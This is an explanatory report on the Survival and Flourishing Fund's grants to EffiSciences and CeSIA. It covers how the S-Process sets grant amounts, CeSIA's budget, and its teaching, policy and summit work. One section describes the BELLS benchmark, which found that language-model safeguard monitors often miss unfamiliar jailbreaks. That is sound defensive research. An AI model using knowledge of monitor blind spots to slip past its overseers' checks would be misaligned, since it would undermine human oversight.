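# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to EffiSciences and CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety

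## Who gives, who receives, and how the amounts are decided

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, is a Paris non-profit that works to reduce the risks of advanced AI through teaching, technical research, policy advice and public outreach. It grew out of a French association called EffiSciences. Both organisations appear in the grant tables of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises expert recommendations on where a few wealthy donors should give. The listed donor for both is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. The grants are small by SFF's standards: $10,000 for EffiSciences in 2023, and for CeSIA, $48,000 in 2024 and $145,000 plus a conditional $53,000 in 2026.

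### From EffiSciences to CeSIA

CeSIA was founded in March 2024 and introduced itself to English-speaking readers on 20 December 2024 in a post on the forum LessWrong. Some of the work the post described was older than CeSIA and had begun with ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp that trains people in technical AI safety. The post distinguished these "historic" teaching activities from the rest of the work, most of which the team had done in the previous six months.

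The two organisations are connected largely through people. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, was previously Head of AI at EffiSciences. He also lists the ML4Good bootcamps and a university course on AI safety among his work. Siméon Campos, a co-founder of EffiSciences, became an adviser to CeSIA. According to the LessWrong post, Alexandre Variengien co-founded CeSIA. At the end of 2024, CeSIA had eight employees, three freelancers and some volunteers.

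CeSIA says its mission is "fostering a culture of AI safety" by informing people about the risks and possible solutions. It argues that technical research will not be enough on its own, because any solution still depends on policymakers and a public who mostly do not know about the problem. This is why CeSIA has a mix of activities and why it focused early on France. The country was due to host an international AI summit in February 2025, and its government favoured open-source AI development, which CeSIA thought could make misuse harder to control.

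It is less clear when CeSIA became legally separate from EffiSciences. SFF's 2024 table lists EffiSciences as the "receiving charity", the legal entity that takes the money, and gives the purpose as "general support of CeSIA". The 2026 entry on SFF's website lists the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA itself as the receiving charity. SFF's 2026 rules require a non-profit either to have charity status or to have a host organisation that does, so CeSIA was very probably a legal entity of its own by then. But it could have registered well before any donor paid it directly, and SFF's 2025 table, which might have narrowed down the date, has no entry for CeSIA.

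### SFF and Jaan Tallinn

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It runs the application forms and the evaluation, and donors use the results to decide where to give. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, established it with Tallinn's support. Its first money, about $2 million in 2019, came from Tallinn through another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists the last round of 2019 at $2.01 million and the main 2024 round at $19.86 million. The main 2026 round came to $63.64 million. By 2026 a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz, appeared alongside Tallinn in many rows of the table, but not in CeSIA's.

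According to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026), Tallinn was one of Skype's founding engineers. He also co-founded two institutions that study threats to human survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. In a short post, *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, he announced a public giving commitment for 2020 to 2024. He also publishes a list of priorities, which the notes to Manifold's podcast interview *Jaan Tallinn* describe as his "top priorities for reducing AI extinction risk". SFF passes these priorities on to applicants and evaluators as guidance. Evaluators sometimes support work outside them, though an organisation devoted to AI safety is unlikely to need that exception.

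The tables published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) list recommendations, which do not prove that anyone paid. SFF states that it "is not a grantmaking entity" and does not distribute grants. Money for charities usually goes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which a donor proposes gifts, and the checks at that stage can add one to three months. In its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), SFF warned that some of the grants in its table "might not happen" if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to complete. Proof of payment therefore has to come from the sender or the recipient. CeSIA partly confirmed payment in a December 2024 post, which thanked SFF among the funders whose grants it had received but gave no amount or date. SFF is unlikely to supply those details, because it does not ask grantees for reports and generally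 does not follow what they do afterwards.

### Applications and Speculation Grants

CeSIA's 2024 and 2026 grant amounts came from SFF's "S-Process" (the S stands for simulation). EffiSciences' 2023 money came from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose awards SFF included in its announcement at Tallinn's request. The description below covers the 2024 round, which SFF documented in some detail.

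Applicants had until 1 July 2024 to complete three linked forms, including a newly required request for a Speculation Grant, a faster award that SFF can arrange before a round ends. In its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund said that it would discard any application without this request. An application was guaranteed consideration only if it also received a Speculation Grant by 17 July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of that year's evaluators, gives the minimum grant as $10,000 in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024).

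Evaluators could also consider applications that had not received a Speculation Grant, and nine organisations in the final 2024 table have none listed. CeSIA has one listed, so it entered by the usual route.

People called Speculators approve these early grants. In February 2025, about 40 Speculators had roughly $20 million of Tallinn's money to direct, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. A Speculator's budget grows if the evaluators in the next round think highly of a grant the Speculator made, and shrinks after a poor choice, so Speculators have a reason to guess what the later evaluators will like.

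An applicant that receives an early Speculation Grant ends up with the larger of that grant and the final recommendation. If the recommendation is larger, the donor pays the difference. Otherwise, the applicant keeps the Speculation Grant and receives nothing more.

Both cases occur in the 2024 table. The Alignment Research Center had a recommendation of $197,000 and had already won $50,000, which left $147,000 to pay. Technology Strategy Roleplay had a recommendation of $9,000 and an early grant of $49,256, so its total stayed at $49,256. CeSIA is an example of the first case. Its $48,000 includes its early grant, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

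### How evaluators' opinions become dollars

Twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, took part in 2024. For each application, a Recommender draws up a marginal value function, which shows how much good each further dollar would do, given what the applicant has already received. The first dollars are normally worth more than later ones. When Zvi first served, in 2021, a Recommender could set only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money became useless, and the curve between those points. By 2024 the function could consist of several straight segments, so a Recommender could give an organisation's first $100,000 very high priority and put almost no value on anything beyond it. Before the change, Zvi says, asking for $500,000 almost automatically improved an applicant's chance of getting the first $100,000.

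Recommenders revise these functions during the round. They meet three or four times, for three hours each, to compare notes, and between meetings they read applications and make calls. Zvi compares the work to blitz chess. There were well over 100 applications, and he read most of them once, judged that they were unlikely to reach his bar, and entered his best estimate on that basis. A low award may therefore mean that several recommenders examined an organisation and had doubts, or that none had time to examine it closely.

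Personal strategy also affects how evaluators rate applicants. Zvi sharply marked down anything that served to recruit and train talent, partly because he expected others to favour it. CeSIA's work began with bootcamps, so it had reason to hope for better ratings from other evaluators.

Tallinn decides how far to trust each Recommender. He draws up his own value functions, which describe how much he values deferring to each of them, and these determine how much money each Recommender controls. The software lets him and the Recommenders see what would result from many different ways of dividing the money, hence the "simulation" in the name.

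The algorithm takes the Recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 from that person's budget to the application their function ranks highest, taking into account all the money each application has been given so far. It stops when the budgets run out. Tallinn can then make final adjustments, and he can also make grants that the process did not endorse.

This example, with invented names and figures, shows what taking turns does. Two Recommenders, Ada and Ben, control $20,000 each. Three applicants can each use at most $20,000.

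| Applicant | Value per dollar to Ada | Value per dollar to Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Yarrow | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Zephyr, first $10,000 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Zephyr, next $10,000 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If Ada and Ben pool their $40,000 and follow the average, Xenon reaches its limit at $20,000, Yarrow gets the other $20,000, and Zephyr gets nothing.

If Ada and Ben take turns instead, Ada gives her first ten turns to Zephyr. After that, she values another dollar to Zephyr at only 2, so she gives her other ten turns to Yarrow. Ben gives all twenty of his to Xenon. Zephyr ends up with $10,000 although Ben thinks it worthless, and Yarrow, which they both like, gets $10,000 instead of $20,000.

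According to its 2024 announcement, SFF intends its process to favour applications that at least one Recommender is excited about, and the amounts do not especially represent the group's average opinion. Zvi says an applicant mostly needs to find a champion. The method suits a funder who would rather back a few unusual successes than avoid every failure. A grant is weak evidence of general approval, since one enthusiastic Recommender may account for all of it.

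### The tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender

In 2024 SFF divided the Recommenders into three panels. The Main Track had six members and continued the earlier rounds under a new name. The Freedom Track and the Fairness Track each had three members, whom SFF picked for their attachment to that track's value. Freedom here means that people can pursue their own goals without arbitrary interference from those in power, and the Freedom Track's concerns included free speech, privacy and the independence of self-governing territories. SFF defines a society as fair when morally arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine people's chances in life. The Fairness Track looked for work on monopoly in AI, on discrimination, and on giving most of the world's population a say. SFF separated the panels because, in its view, each value tends to draw its strongest supporters from one side of politics and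 can lose out when a mixed group has to agree.

An applicant could flag its proposal for either special track, but all three tracks considered every eligible application. A figure in the Freedom column therefore shows who wanted to give the money, and the applicant does not necessarily work on freedom. Zvi, who sat on that track, asked at the first session how much weight freedom should carry and was told that it should carry some, but not exclude other considerations. He found few applications with a strong freedom argument and gave to what seemed best to him overall. A drawback of the division was that he could compare notes with only two other people.

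The table's fourth column is for the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator with its own budget, whose value functions are the average of all the other Recommenders'. In 2024 SFF described it as an equally weighted average. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) defines it more fully, with weights chosen so that each Recommender has the same influence.

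Its effect shows up if it joins Ada and Ben with $10,000. It and Ben both rank Xenon first, so together they fill Xenon after ten turns each. Ben gives his remaining $10,000 to Yarrow, his best remaining option, which also gets Ada's second $10,000. Yarrow is then back at $20,000, and Zephyr keeps its $10,000.

In the real round, the Synthetic Mean Recommender accounted for $1.69 million, against $11.78 million from the Main Track, $3.29 million from Freedom and $2.26 million from Fairness. An organisation's total is the sum of the four columns. For some applicants, the whole total came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, including the $97,000 recommended for The Future Society, an AI policy group.

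## What was recommended in each round, and how much of CeSIA's budget it covered

SFF has run five main rounds since the start of 2023, and EffiSciences or CeSIA appears in three of them. The firm awards add up to $203,000, most of it from 2026. Before 2026 the total was $58,000, of which $48,000 was recommended through SFF's own process.

| Round | Recipient | Amount | Recommended by | Total recommended | Share |
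|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | None | – | – | $21 million | – |
| Second half of 2023 | EffiSciences | $10,000 | Lightspeed Grants | $9.62 million (Lightspeed only) | 0.10% |
| 2024 | CeSIA | $48,000 | SFF | $19.01 million | 0.25% |
| 2025 | None | – | – | $34.33 million | – |
| 2026 | CeSIA | $145,000, plus a conditional $53,000 | SFF | $63.64 million | 0.23% (0.31% with the conditional part) |

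### 2023: $10,000 from Lightspeed

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists 30 awards for the first half of that year. The smallest is $22,000, and none is for EffiSciences.

Lightspeed Grants ran at the same time as SFF's next round, with its own evaluators. The two programmes had similar applicants, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and SFF's evaluators took them into account so that an organisation that had applied to both would not receive too much (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Lightspeed awarded its money in two tranches, and EffiSciences received its whole $10,000 in the first.

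EffiSciences has $0 in the column for SFF's own process. It may not have applied to SFF, or the evaluators may have thought $10,000 was enough or seen no good case for funding it. Most of Lightspeed's grantees have a zero in that column, so the zero is weak evidence about EffiSciences in particular.

Lightspeed made many small grants, including two of $1,000, but it also awarded $325,800 to the "Campos Safer AI Project", more than 32 times what EffiSciences got. The name suggests that the grant was for SaferAI, the French organisation that EffiSciences co-founder Siméon Campos founded to work on AI risk management. If so, Lightspeed was willing to fund people from EffiSciences but gave most of that money to a different organisation.

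### 2024: $48,000 for CeSIA

CeSIA's $48,000 recommendation was small for the 2024 round. Only 11 of the 80 recommendations in the table were smaller, and the median was about $144,000. The Main Track contributed $11,000, the Freedom Track $20,000, the Synthetic Mean Recommender $17,000, and the Fairness Track nothing. CeSIA already had a $20,000 Speculation Grant, which left $28,000 for Tallinn to pay.

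The money was to go through EffiSciences because it was CeSIA's "current legal structure until we register it as a separate non-profit", as CeSIA's head of operations, Florent Berthet, wrote in a comment under the centre's appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. He told donors to give to EffiSciences and said he would allocate all of a donation to CeSIA if he could recognise the donor's name.

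The Main Track gave CeSIA less than 0.1% of the money it had to distribute, and the Freedom Track gave 0.6% of its own. The Synthetic Mean Recommender, which follows the evaluators' average valuations, gave 1%. Evaluators on the whole probably thought fairly well of CeSIA, but nobody on the Main Track seems to have wanted to make it a priority.

Several other groups that work on AI policy in Europe were in the same position, according to figures from the Survival and Flourishing Fund:

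- SaferAI had $95,000, of which $72,000 came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.
- Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, had $70,000, all of it from that source.
- Talos Network, which trains people for careers in European AI policy, had $123,000, including $59,000 from it.
- The Future Society's $97,000 came entirely from it.

The five organisations, including CeSIA, received $433,000 in total. The Synthetic Mean Recommender accounted for 73% of that money but only 9% of the round's total. Without its contributions, the five would have received $118,000, unless other evaluators had stepped in. Not every European group relied on it so heavily. The Main Track alone gave $194,000 to Langsikt, a Norwegian policy centre, and $344,000 to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva.

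SFF also simulated what the evaluators would have done with an extra $5 million and $10 million, and published the results to help applicants find other donors. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) includes an organisation only if the extra amount came to at least $100,000 or at least 10% of its original request. Neither EffiSciences nor CeSIA is among the receiving charities.

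So even with another $10 million in the round, CeSIA would have gained less than $100,000 and less than a tenth of what it had asked for. SFF does not publish the requests. If CeSIA had asked for $338,000, its 12-month budget on Manifund, it would have gained less than $33,800. That could still have been a large addition to a $48,000 grant, so CeSIA's absence from the list does not mean that the evaluators saw no value in giving it more money. Among the organizations on the list, SaferAI would have gained $60,000, Pour Demain $40,000 and The Future Society $130,000. Talos Network, like CeSIA, is not on the list. CeSIA also missed out on the free advertising to other donors that a place on the list would have given it.

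### No entry in 2025, and a larger grant in 2026

SFF recommended far more money in 2025 than in 2024. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AI's share at about $29 million of the $34.33 million total. A general move away from CeSIA's field therefore cannot explain why CeSIA is missing.

CeSIA may not have applied, it may have applied without getting the Speculation Grant that guarantees consideration, or the evaluators may have considered it and given it nothing. The table doesn't show which of these happened. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says the table contains "most" of the final recommendations and warns that others might appear later. CeSIA could also have received money from elsewhere, including from Tallinn. Since 2024, SFF has had an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications, and these are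 separate from the S-Process table.

The corresponding list of further opportunities does not show whether CeSIA applied either. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses the same threshold as the year before, and this time the larger simulation added $15 million. The list includes some organisations with no award in the main table, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, with $360,000 in the smaller simulation, so an applicant that narrowly missed an award could have appeared there. CeSIA's absence is consistent with either no application or one that fell well short of an award.

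Pour Demain and Talos Network also disappeared from the main table in 2025, while the recommendations for the other two groups rose to $311,000 for SaferAI and $336,000 for The Future Society. Of SaferAI's amount, $111,000 was a matching pledge, under which Tallinn would pay one dollar for each dollar other donors gave by the end of 2025.

Nearly all the money for SaferAI and The Future Society came from the Freedom Track. It gave SaferAI $307,000, after giving it nothing in 2024, and supplied The Future Society's entire award. The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave neither of them anything this time. They no longer depended on average opinion, because at least one evaluator on the Freedom Track now wanted to fund them heavily. The track also had much more money to give, recommending $13.99 million when SFF had expected between $2 million and $4 million.

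CeSIA received $20,000 from the Freedom Track in 2024, but that is not much of a guide to how an application from it would have fared in 2025. Two of the track's three 2024 evaluators, Zvi and Nell Watson, served again in 2025, yet Talos Network, which received $64,000 from the same track in 2024, is absent in 2025. SFF tells applicants not to treat past funding as a sign of future success. Evaluators change from round to round, and SFF notes that new ones may have different opinions of the same application.

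In 2026 SFF recommended $145,000 for CeSIA, three times the 2024 amount. The main round also roughly tripled, so CeSIA's share of it barely changed, at just under 0.25%. The larger grant is therefore weak evidence that evaluators rated CeSIA more highly relative to other applicants than before. The comparison is rough because the 2026 total probably includes money from Dustin Moskovitz, who did not contribute to CeSIA's award. CeSIA's share of Tallinn's money alone would be higher.

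The further $53,000 is presumably a matching pledge, since SFF continued that programme in 2026. Under the 2025 rules, an organisation chose how much the funder would give for each outside dollar, from 25 cents to $4. On those terms, CeSIA would have to raise between $13,250 at the highest rate and $212,000 at the lowest to collect the full $53,000. It is safer to count this money separately until CeSIA or SFF reports that CeSIA has raised the required outside funds.

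### The 2024 grant and CeSIA's budget

The best measure of what $48,000 meant to CeSIA is the budget in its Manifund appeal. CeSIA published it after its founding in spring 2024 and before the Paris summit of February 2025, which one commenter mentions as still to come. It covers 12 months:

- $212,000 for salaries, equivalent to six full-time posts;
- $74,000 for programmes, made up of $50,000 for research grants and internships and $24,000 for talks, round tables and workshops;
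- $52,000 for general expenses such as offices, equipment, travel and computing.

SFF's recommendation of $48,000 is 14% of the $338,000 total. CeSIA had already raised $150,000, so it still needed $188,000, and the recommendation covered 26% of that. The $150,000 may have included the $20,000 Speculation Grant, in which case only the remaining $28,000 was new money, or 15% of what CeSIA still needed.

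CeSIA said that existing money covered its heads of research and policy and half of its executive director's post. At the budget's average salary of about $35,000, these posts would cost roughly $88,000, well short of $150,000. Either those people earned considerably more than the average, or CeSIA had set aside some of the money for other costs.

The 14% is probably too high as a share of what CeSIA actually spent, because by the end of 2024 its staff had outgrown the six full-time posts in the plan and its costs had probably grown too. The timing is also uncertain, since CeSIA could have received its Speculation Grant months before the rest.

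At the average salary, $48,000 would have paid one person for about 16 months. It could instead have covered nearly all the general expenses, or twice the cost of the talks and workshops. It would have covered CeSIA's whole budget for about seven weeks. These comparisons only illustrate the size of the grant, which was for general support and could be spent on any of CeSIA's work.

The share covered in 2026 cannot be calculated without a budget for that year. CeSIA was larger by then, so $145,000 may have covered a similar or smaller share of its costs.

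### Other funders

Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave EffiSciences much more than Lightspeed did in 2023. It made several grants that year, including one of $205,000 in July, which was more than 20 times the size of Lightspeed's grant and more than four times what SFF recommended for CeSIA a year later.

Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving and is still by far the biggest funder of AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking funding, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, compared with $35 million in 89 grants from SFF. An organisation such as CeSIA could do without SFF for a year if it had support from a funder of that size. It is not known whether CeSIA did so in 2025.

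CeSIA was still looking for money at the end of that year. Its second Manifund appeal, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, was for at least $150,000 to campaign for international limits on dangerous AI in the first half of 2026. The full 12-month plan would cost about $400,000, more than CeSIA's entire 2024 budget. In early December 2025, with 30 days left, the appeal had raised nothing. CeSIA wanted the money to cover the period "while institutional funding is finalized", so it expected larger funders to come in later, but it did not name them.

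Another CeSIA appeal, *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, sought funding for one full-time post for three to six months to advise YouTubers who make videos about AI. CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* invited job applications by 22 May 2026, four months before SFF expected to announce its main awards. CeSIA evidently had enough money, or enough confidence of getting it, to recruit without waiting for SFF.

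### The case for funding CeSIA, and the doubts

In its first Manifund appeal, CeSIA relied heavily on its team's work at EffiSciences. It said that in two years the team had taught more than 1,000 students and steered over 30 people towards careers in AI safety, and that other countries had copied its bootcamps. CeSIA was also starting to build tools that might help implement the EU's AI Act, and argued that this technical work would earn it credibility with public institutions. A commenter, Nathan Metzger, added that the coming summit made France strategically valuable and that work there was badly underfunded.

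This record was strongest in training, but CeSIA was asking donors to fund much other work too. It admitted that public advocacy had not previously been a priority. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, thought that advocacy, research and training were very different things for such a small, new organisation to attempt at once, and asked whether CeSIA would be spread too thin.

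Berthet agreed that this was a risk and said CeSIA might have to narrow its work. For now, he preferred to try several approaches and drop the less useful ones. He also argued that the approaches supported each other, because training brought in volunteers (CeSIA had more than 15) and research helped it gain access to public institutions. The research needed only a few people. Public outreach took about half of one employee's time, plus three or four volunteers.

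That is a reasonable answer for a new organisation, but it confirms part of Nanda's concern. Half a post is very little for what was supposed to become a core activity, and CeSIA was still recruiting for its policy role. More money would have helped with both. CeSIA listed a shortage of funds and experienced staff among the most likely causes of failure, and said it was hard to find people who knew the subject well and had policy connections.

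Metzger complained in a comment that he had been unable to give through Manifund because the appeal had a high minimum, a short deadline and very little publicity. His comment suggests that the appeal closed without reaching its target, though he does not say how much it raised.

By the second appeal, CeSIA's argument was mostly about timing. France would hold the G7 presidency in 2026, and CeSIA feared that the year's diplomatic meetings might be the last good opportunity before AI outpaced regulation. It also said that other organisations active at the United Nations had told it they would not work on such limits, so a donor's money would not duplicate anyone else's. The appeal quotes Jérôme Barbier, a specialist in technology diplomacy, who saw a "significant chance of success" given enough resources. Barbier is also listed among the project's advisers and partners, so donors had reason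 to seek a more independent opinion.

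## What CeSIA did with its funding, including at the Paris summit

CeSIA could spend SFF's $48,000 on anything, so nobody can trace it to a particular course, paper or event. CeSIA probably won its $20,000 Speculation Grant by mid-July 2024, around when its 12-month budget started, and the other $28,000 would have come some months later. The money could therefore have supported any budgeted work between July 2024 and the middle of 2025, though CeSIA might have done that work without it.

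Without SFF, CeSIA would presumably have cut whatever it valued least. Its head of operations, Florent Berthet, wrote in comments on CeSIA's first Manifund appeal that the teaching was "very much worth keeping". If money or staff ran short, he said, the researchers would keep to a few benchmarks instead of adding more, and CeSIA could scale back some public outreach. Extra benchmarks and outreach are therefore the most likely things that another $48,000 made possible, although Berthet was not talking about SFF in particular.

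| Activity | When | Funder of its own | Timing against the 2024 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good bootcamps | From 2022 | Erasmus+, for some of them | Before and during |
| University courses | From 2022 | None named | Before, during and after |
| AI Safety Atlas | From 2024 | Open Philanthropy; a donor on Manifund | During and after |
| BELLS benchmark | 2024, follow-up in 2025 | None named | First version at the start, follow-up during or after |
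| Work with YouTubers | Mostly late 2024 | None named | During |
| EU Code of Practice | 2024–2025 | None named | During |
| Paris summit events | Late 2024 to February 2025 | None named | During |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | 2025–2026 | None named | Mostly after |
| Evaluation for the EU AI Office | 2026–2028 | Presumably the EU | After |

### Teaching

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie designed the ML4Good curriculum in 2022 and led the first bootcamps in France. An early count on his website lists three bootcamps in France, two in Switzerland and one in Germany. The ninth took place in Brazil in July 2024, and according to CeSIA it led to four new or revived AI safety groups in Latin America. By 2026 there had been more than 20 bootcamps.

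In a 2026 CV, Segerie reports that 98% of participants would recommend the bootcamp. This measures satisfaction, but the programme's purpose is to get people into AI safety work. The claimed number of people who have made that move rose from more than 30 in 2024 to "hundreds of professionals" in the CV, with former participants at the EU AI Office and the French AI company Mistral. The number of bootcamps only about doubled over that period, so CeSIA may have started counting differently. Some of these people would also have changed careers anyway, since those who give up ten days for a bootcamp are already interested.

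The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the ML4Good bootcamps. SFF's later money for CeSIA is unlikely to have paid for them, because at the end of 2024 CeSIA was handing ML4Good to a new organisation, which planned ten bootcamps a year. The $10,000 that Lightspeed awarded EffiSciences in 2023 is more likely to have done so, because teaching was then the main part of EffiSciences' AI safety work.

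Segerie also teaches the Turing Seminar, an accredited course on the safety of general-purpose AI, at two leading Paris universities, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay. At ENS Paris-Saclay it is part of the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning. In December 2024 CeSIA called it the only such course in France and, with a question mark, the first in continental Europe. By 2026 CeSIA had dropped the question mark, and Segerie's CV calls it the first in the EU. The course reaches students who are likely to end up building AI systems, and it probably requires little from CeSIA beyond a teacher's time.

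The AI Safety Atlas, a textbook, grew out of this course. Its nine chapters begin with what AI can do and what could go wrong, and end with interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In *AI Safety Atlas*, Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) name Open Philanthropy as the project's funder. In its December 2024 post, however, CeSIA gives most of the credit to Ryan Kidd, who supported the book through a Manifund regrant, meaning he chose where to direct money from the platform. The two may have paid for different stages. Either way, the textbook had other funding and did not much need SFF's. Segerie says that more than 1,000 students have used the textbook.

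### Testing the safeguards around language models

CeSIA's main research project is BELLS, the Benchmark for the Evaluation of LLM Safeguards. Companies often add separate monitoring software, called safeguards, to a language model to catch misuse. BELLS tests these safeguards, whereas safety tests usually examine the model itself. The researchers ran a range of safeguards on several datasets and recorded how many problem cases each one detected.

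Every safeguard had a detection rate below 34.2% on at least one dataset of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its own rules. The safeguards were often weak in situations that their training had not covered, so a company that tested its monitor only on familiar cases could get a good score and miss this weakness.

The result depends on which datasets the researchers included, because one very hard dataset is enough to make every safeguard fail somewhere. A bad result was also useful to CeSIA, which wrote that research could create "new narratives" for its talks on AI risk. The narrative it drew from BELLS was that evaluations and safeguards "are not ready yet". CeSIA's interest in a bad result is a good reason for other groups to repeat the tests. The exact figures are also dated, since they describe products from 2024.

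Diego Dorn, Alexandre Variengien, Segerie and Vincent Corruble presented BELLS at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. CeSIA was already working on BELLS when it published its first Manifund appeal, so SFF's money came too late for much of the first version. A follow-up paper on detecting misuse appeared in 2025. The timing makes SFF support more plausible for this paper, and Berthet had said that such additional work would depend on money and staff.

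The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that advises on policy, lists BELLS in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. In its profile of Variengien, the OECD describes the project as connecting technical research and governance by having a third party evaluate safety measures. The listing helps policymakers find the benchmark, but it doesn't show that any company improved its safeguards as a result.

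CeSIA also looked into "constructability", the idea that people might write a very capable AI as ordinary, readable code instead of training it. CeSIA called this work very exploratory.

### Advice to governments, and YouTube

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice explains how they can comply. CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of drafting. According to Segerie's CV, the final draft included some of CeSIA's recommendations word for word, but the CV does not identify them. This claim is stronger than most in CeSIA's record because anyone with CeSIA's submissions could check it against the code. But many organisations took part, and several may have asked for the same wording.

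CeSIA worked with the OECD on how to set numerical thresholds for acceptable risk, and wrote about the world's AI safety institutes for the OECD's policy blog. Its round tables, later called the Turing Dialogues, included Mistral, Mozilla and the French data-protection and cybersecurity agencies. If SFF's money was spread evenly over the whole 2024 budget, about $3,400 of it went to talks, round tables and workshops.

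CeSIA also says that it advised the French government on setting up a national AI safety institute. France announced one, INESIA, shortly before the Paris summit. CeSIA had expected the national metrology laboratory, with which it had close links, to set up the institute. According to Indiplomacy, INESIA is instead led by the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and a directorate for enterprise. The laboratory is one of several members. Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, notes that the government created no new legal structure for INESIA. CeSIA may have influenced the details, but France would very probably have created an institute without it, because ten countries and the EU had already pledged to set up such institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

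The outreach reached far more people. CeSIA advised, worked with or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month. Segerie later put the figure at 3.5 million and called the strategy "very cost effective". CeSIA estimated that the video had reached almost 10% of French YouTube users. Three million is roughly 10% if half of France uses YouTube, but this treats every view as a different person in France. Some people will have watched twice, and others live in Belgium, Switzerland or Quebec.

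The cost was probably low, since CeSIA had few people working on outreach. There is no measure of whether viewers changed their minds or remembered anything. The firm OpinionWay later polled French opinion for CeSIA, but without an earlier poll for comparison, we can't use the results to tell whether viewers' opinions changed. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports that 8% of respondents wanted faster AI development, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it.

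### The Paris AI Action Summit

France and India co-chaired the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. CeSIA had been preparing for months. It answered the organisers' expert consultation, and the consultation's final report cited CeSIA 11 times. It also helped with a symposium in Paris, where the speakers included two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Dan Nechita, who had led technical negotiations on the AI Act. According to CeSIA, everyone on the panel was interested in "red lines", limits that no AI developer or user should cross.

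CeSIA wrote in the summary of its December 2024 post that it had "organized" the Sorbonne University symposium, and further down that it had "co-organized" it. But Sorbonne University names Corruble as the organiser and CeSIA as one of three supporting bodies. The difference is partly a formality, since Corruble was also CeSIA's part-time scientific director. CeSIA gave the morning tutorial, which drew on the first chapters of the Atlas and sold out.

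On the morning of 11 February, during the summit, CeSIA held an official side event with Sorbonne University about AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and advise governments. *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks*, an announcement from SCAI, the university's AI centre, lists the British institute and, subject to change, INESIA and the EU AI Office as expected participants. According to CeSIA's sign-up form, *Registation*, the discussion would cover the institutes' first joint results and how they could do more to support scientific research. The form was created in an EffiSciences account, so the two organisations were apparently still sharing some administration.

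It is not known who spoke or whether the event led to anything, and later accounts disagree. Segerie's CV lists the partners as GovAI and METR, two AI research organisations, and the UN. SCAI (2025) credited CeSIA with an international conference at the OECD on 6 and 7 February, attended by Nobel and Turing Prize winners. The date and place do not match the side event, so SCAI may have confused it with a different conference. The announcements are more reliable evidence, and they describe a meeting of an hour or two.

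The summit ended with the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), a statement on making AI sustainable and inclusive. China, India and the EU supported it, but the United States and Britain did not. The supporters wanted a "global dialogue" on governing AI and less market concentration, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

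Most analysts with an interest in safety were disappointed. *The Paris Summit: Au Revoir, global AI Safety?*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, found no substantial safety commitments in the declaration. In Washington, CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* described a move from an exclusive focus on safety to promoting the use of AI. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reached a similar view. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence institute RUSI, described the summit as a setback for managing AI risk but a successful fundraiser, and noted that France had invited many more countries than earlier hosts. CeSIA later agreed with the critics and saw no significant progress on coordinating against the risks.

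CeSIA got its arguments into the preparations, but the governments adopted little of what it wanted. The declaration might have been even weaker without groups like CeSIA, but there is no good way to test that.

No known document links SFF's money to any of this work. When CeSIA thanked its funders in December 2024, it divided their grants into unrestricted money and support for particular projects, and SFF's general support belongs in the first group. The summit work fits the dates of the funding, and the budget had a line for events, but the same is true of nearly everything else CeSIA did that winter.

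### The campaign for red lines

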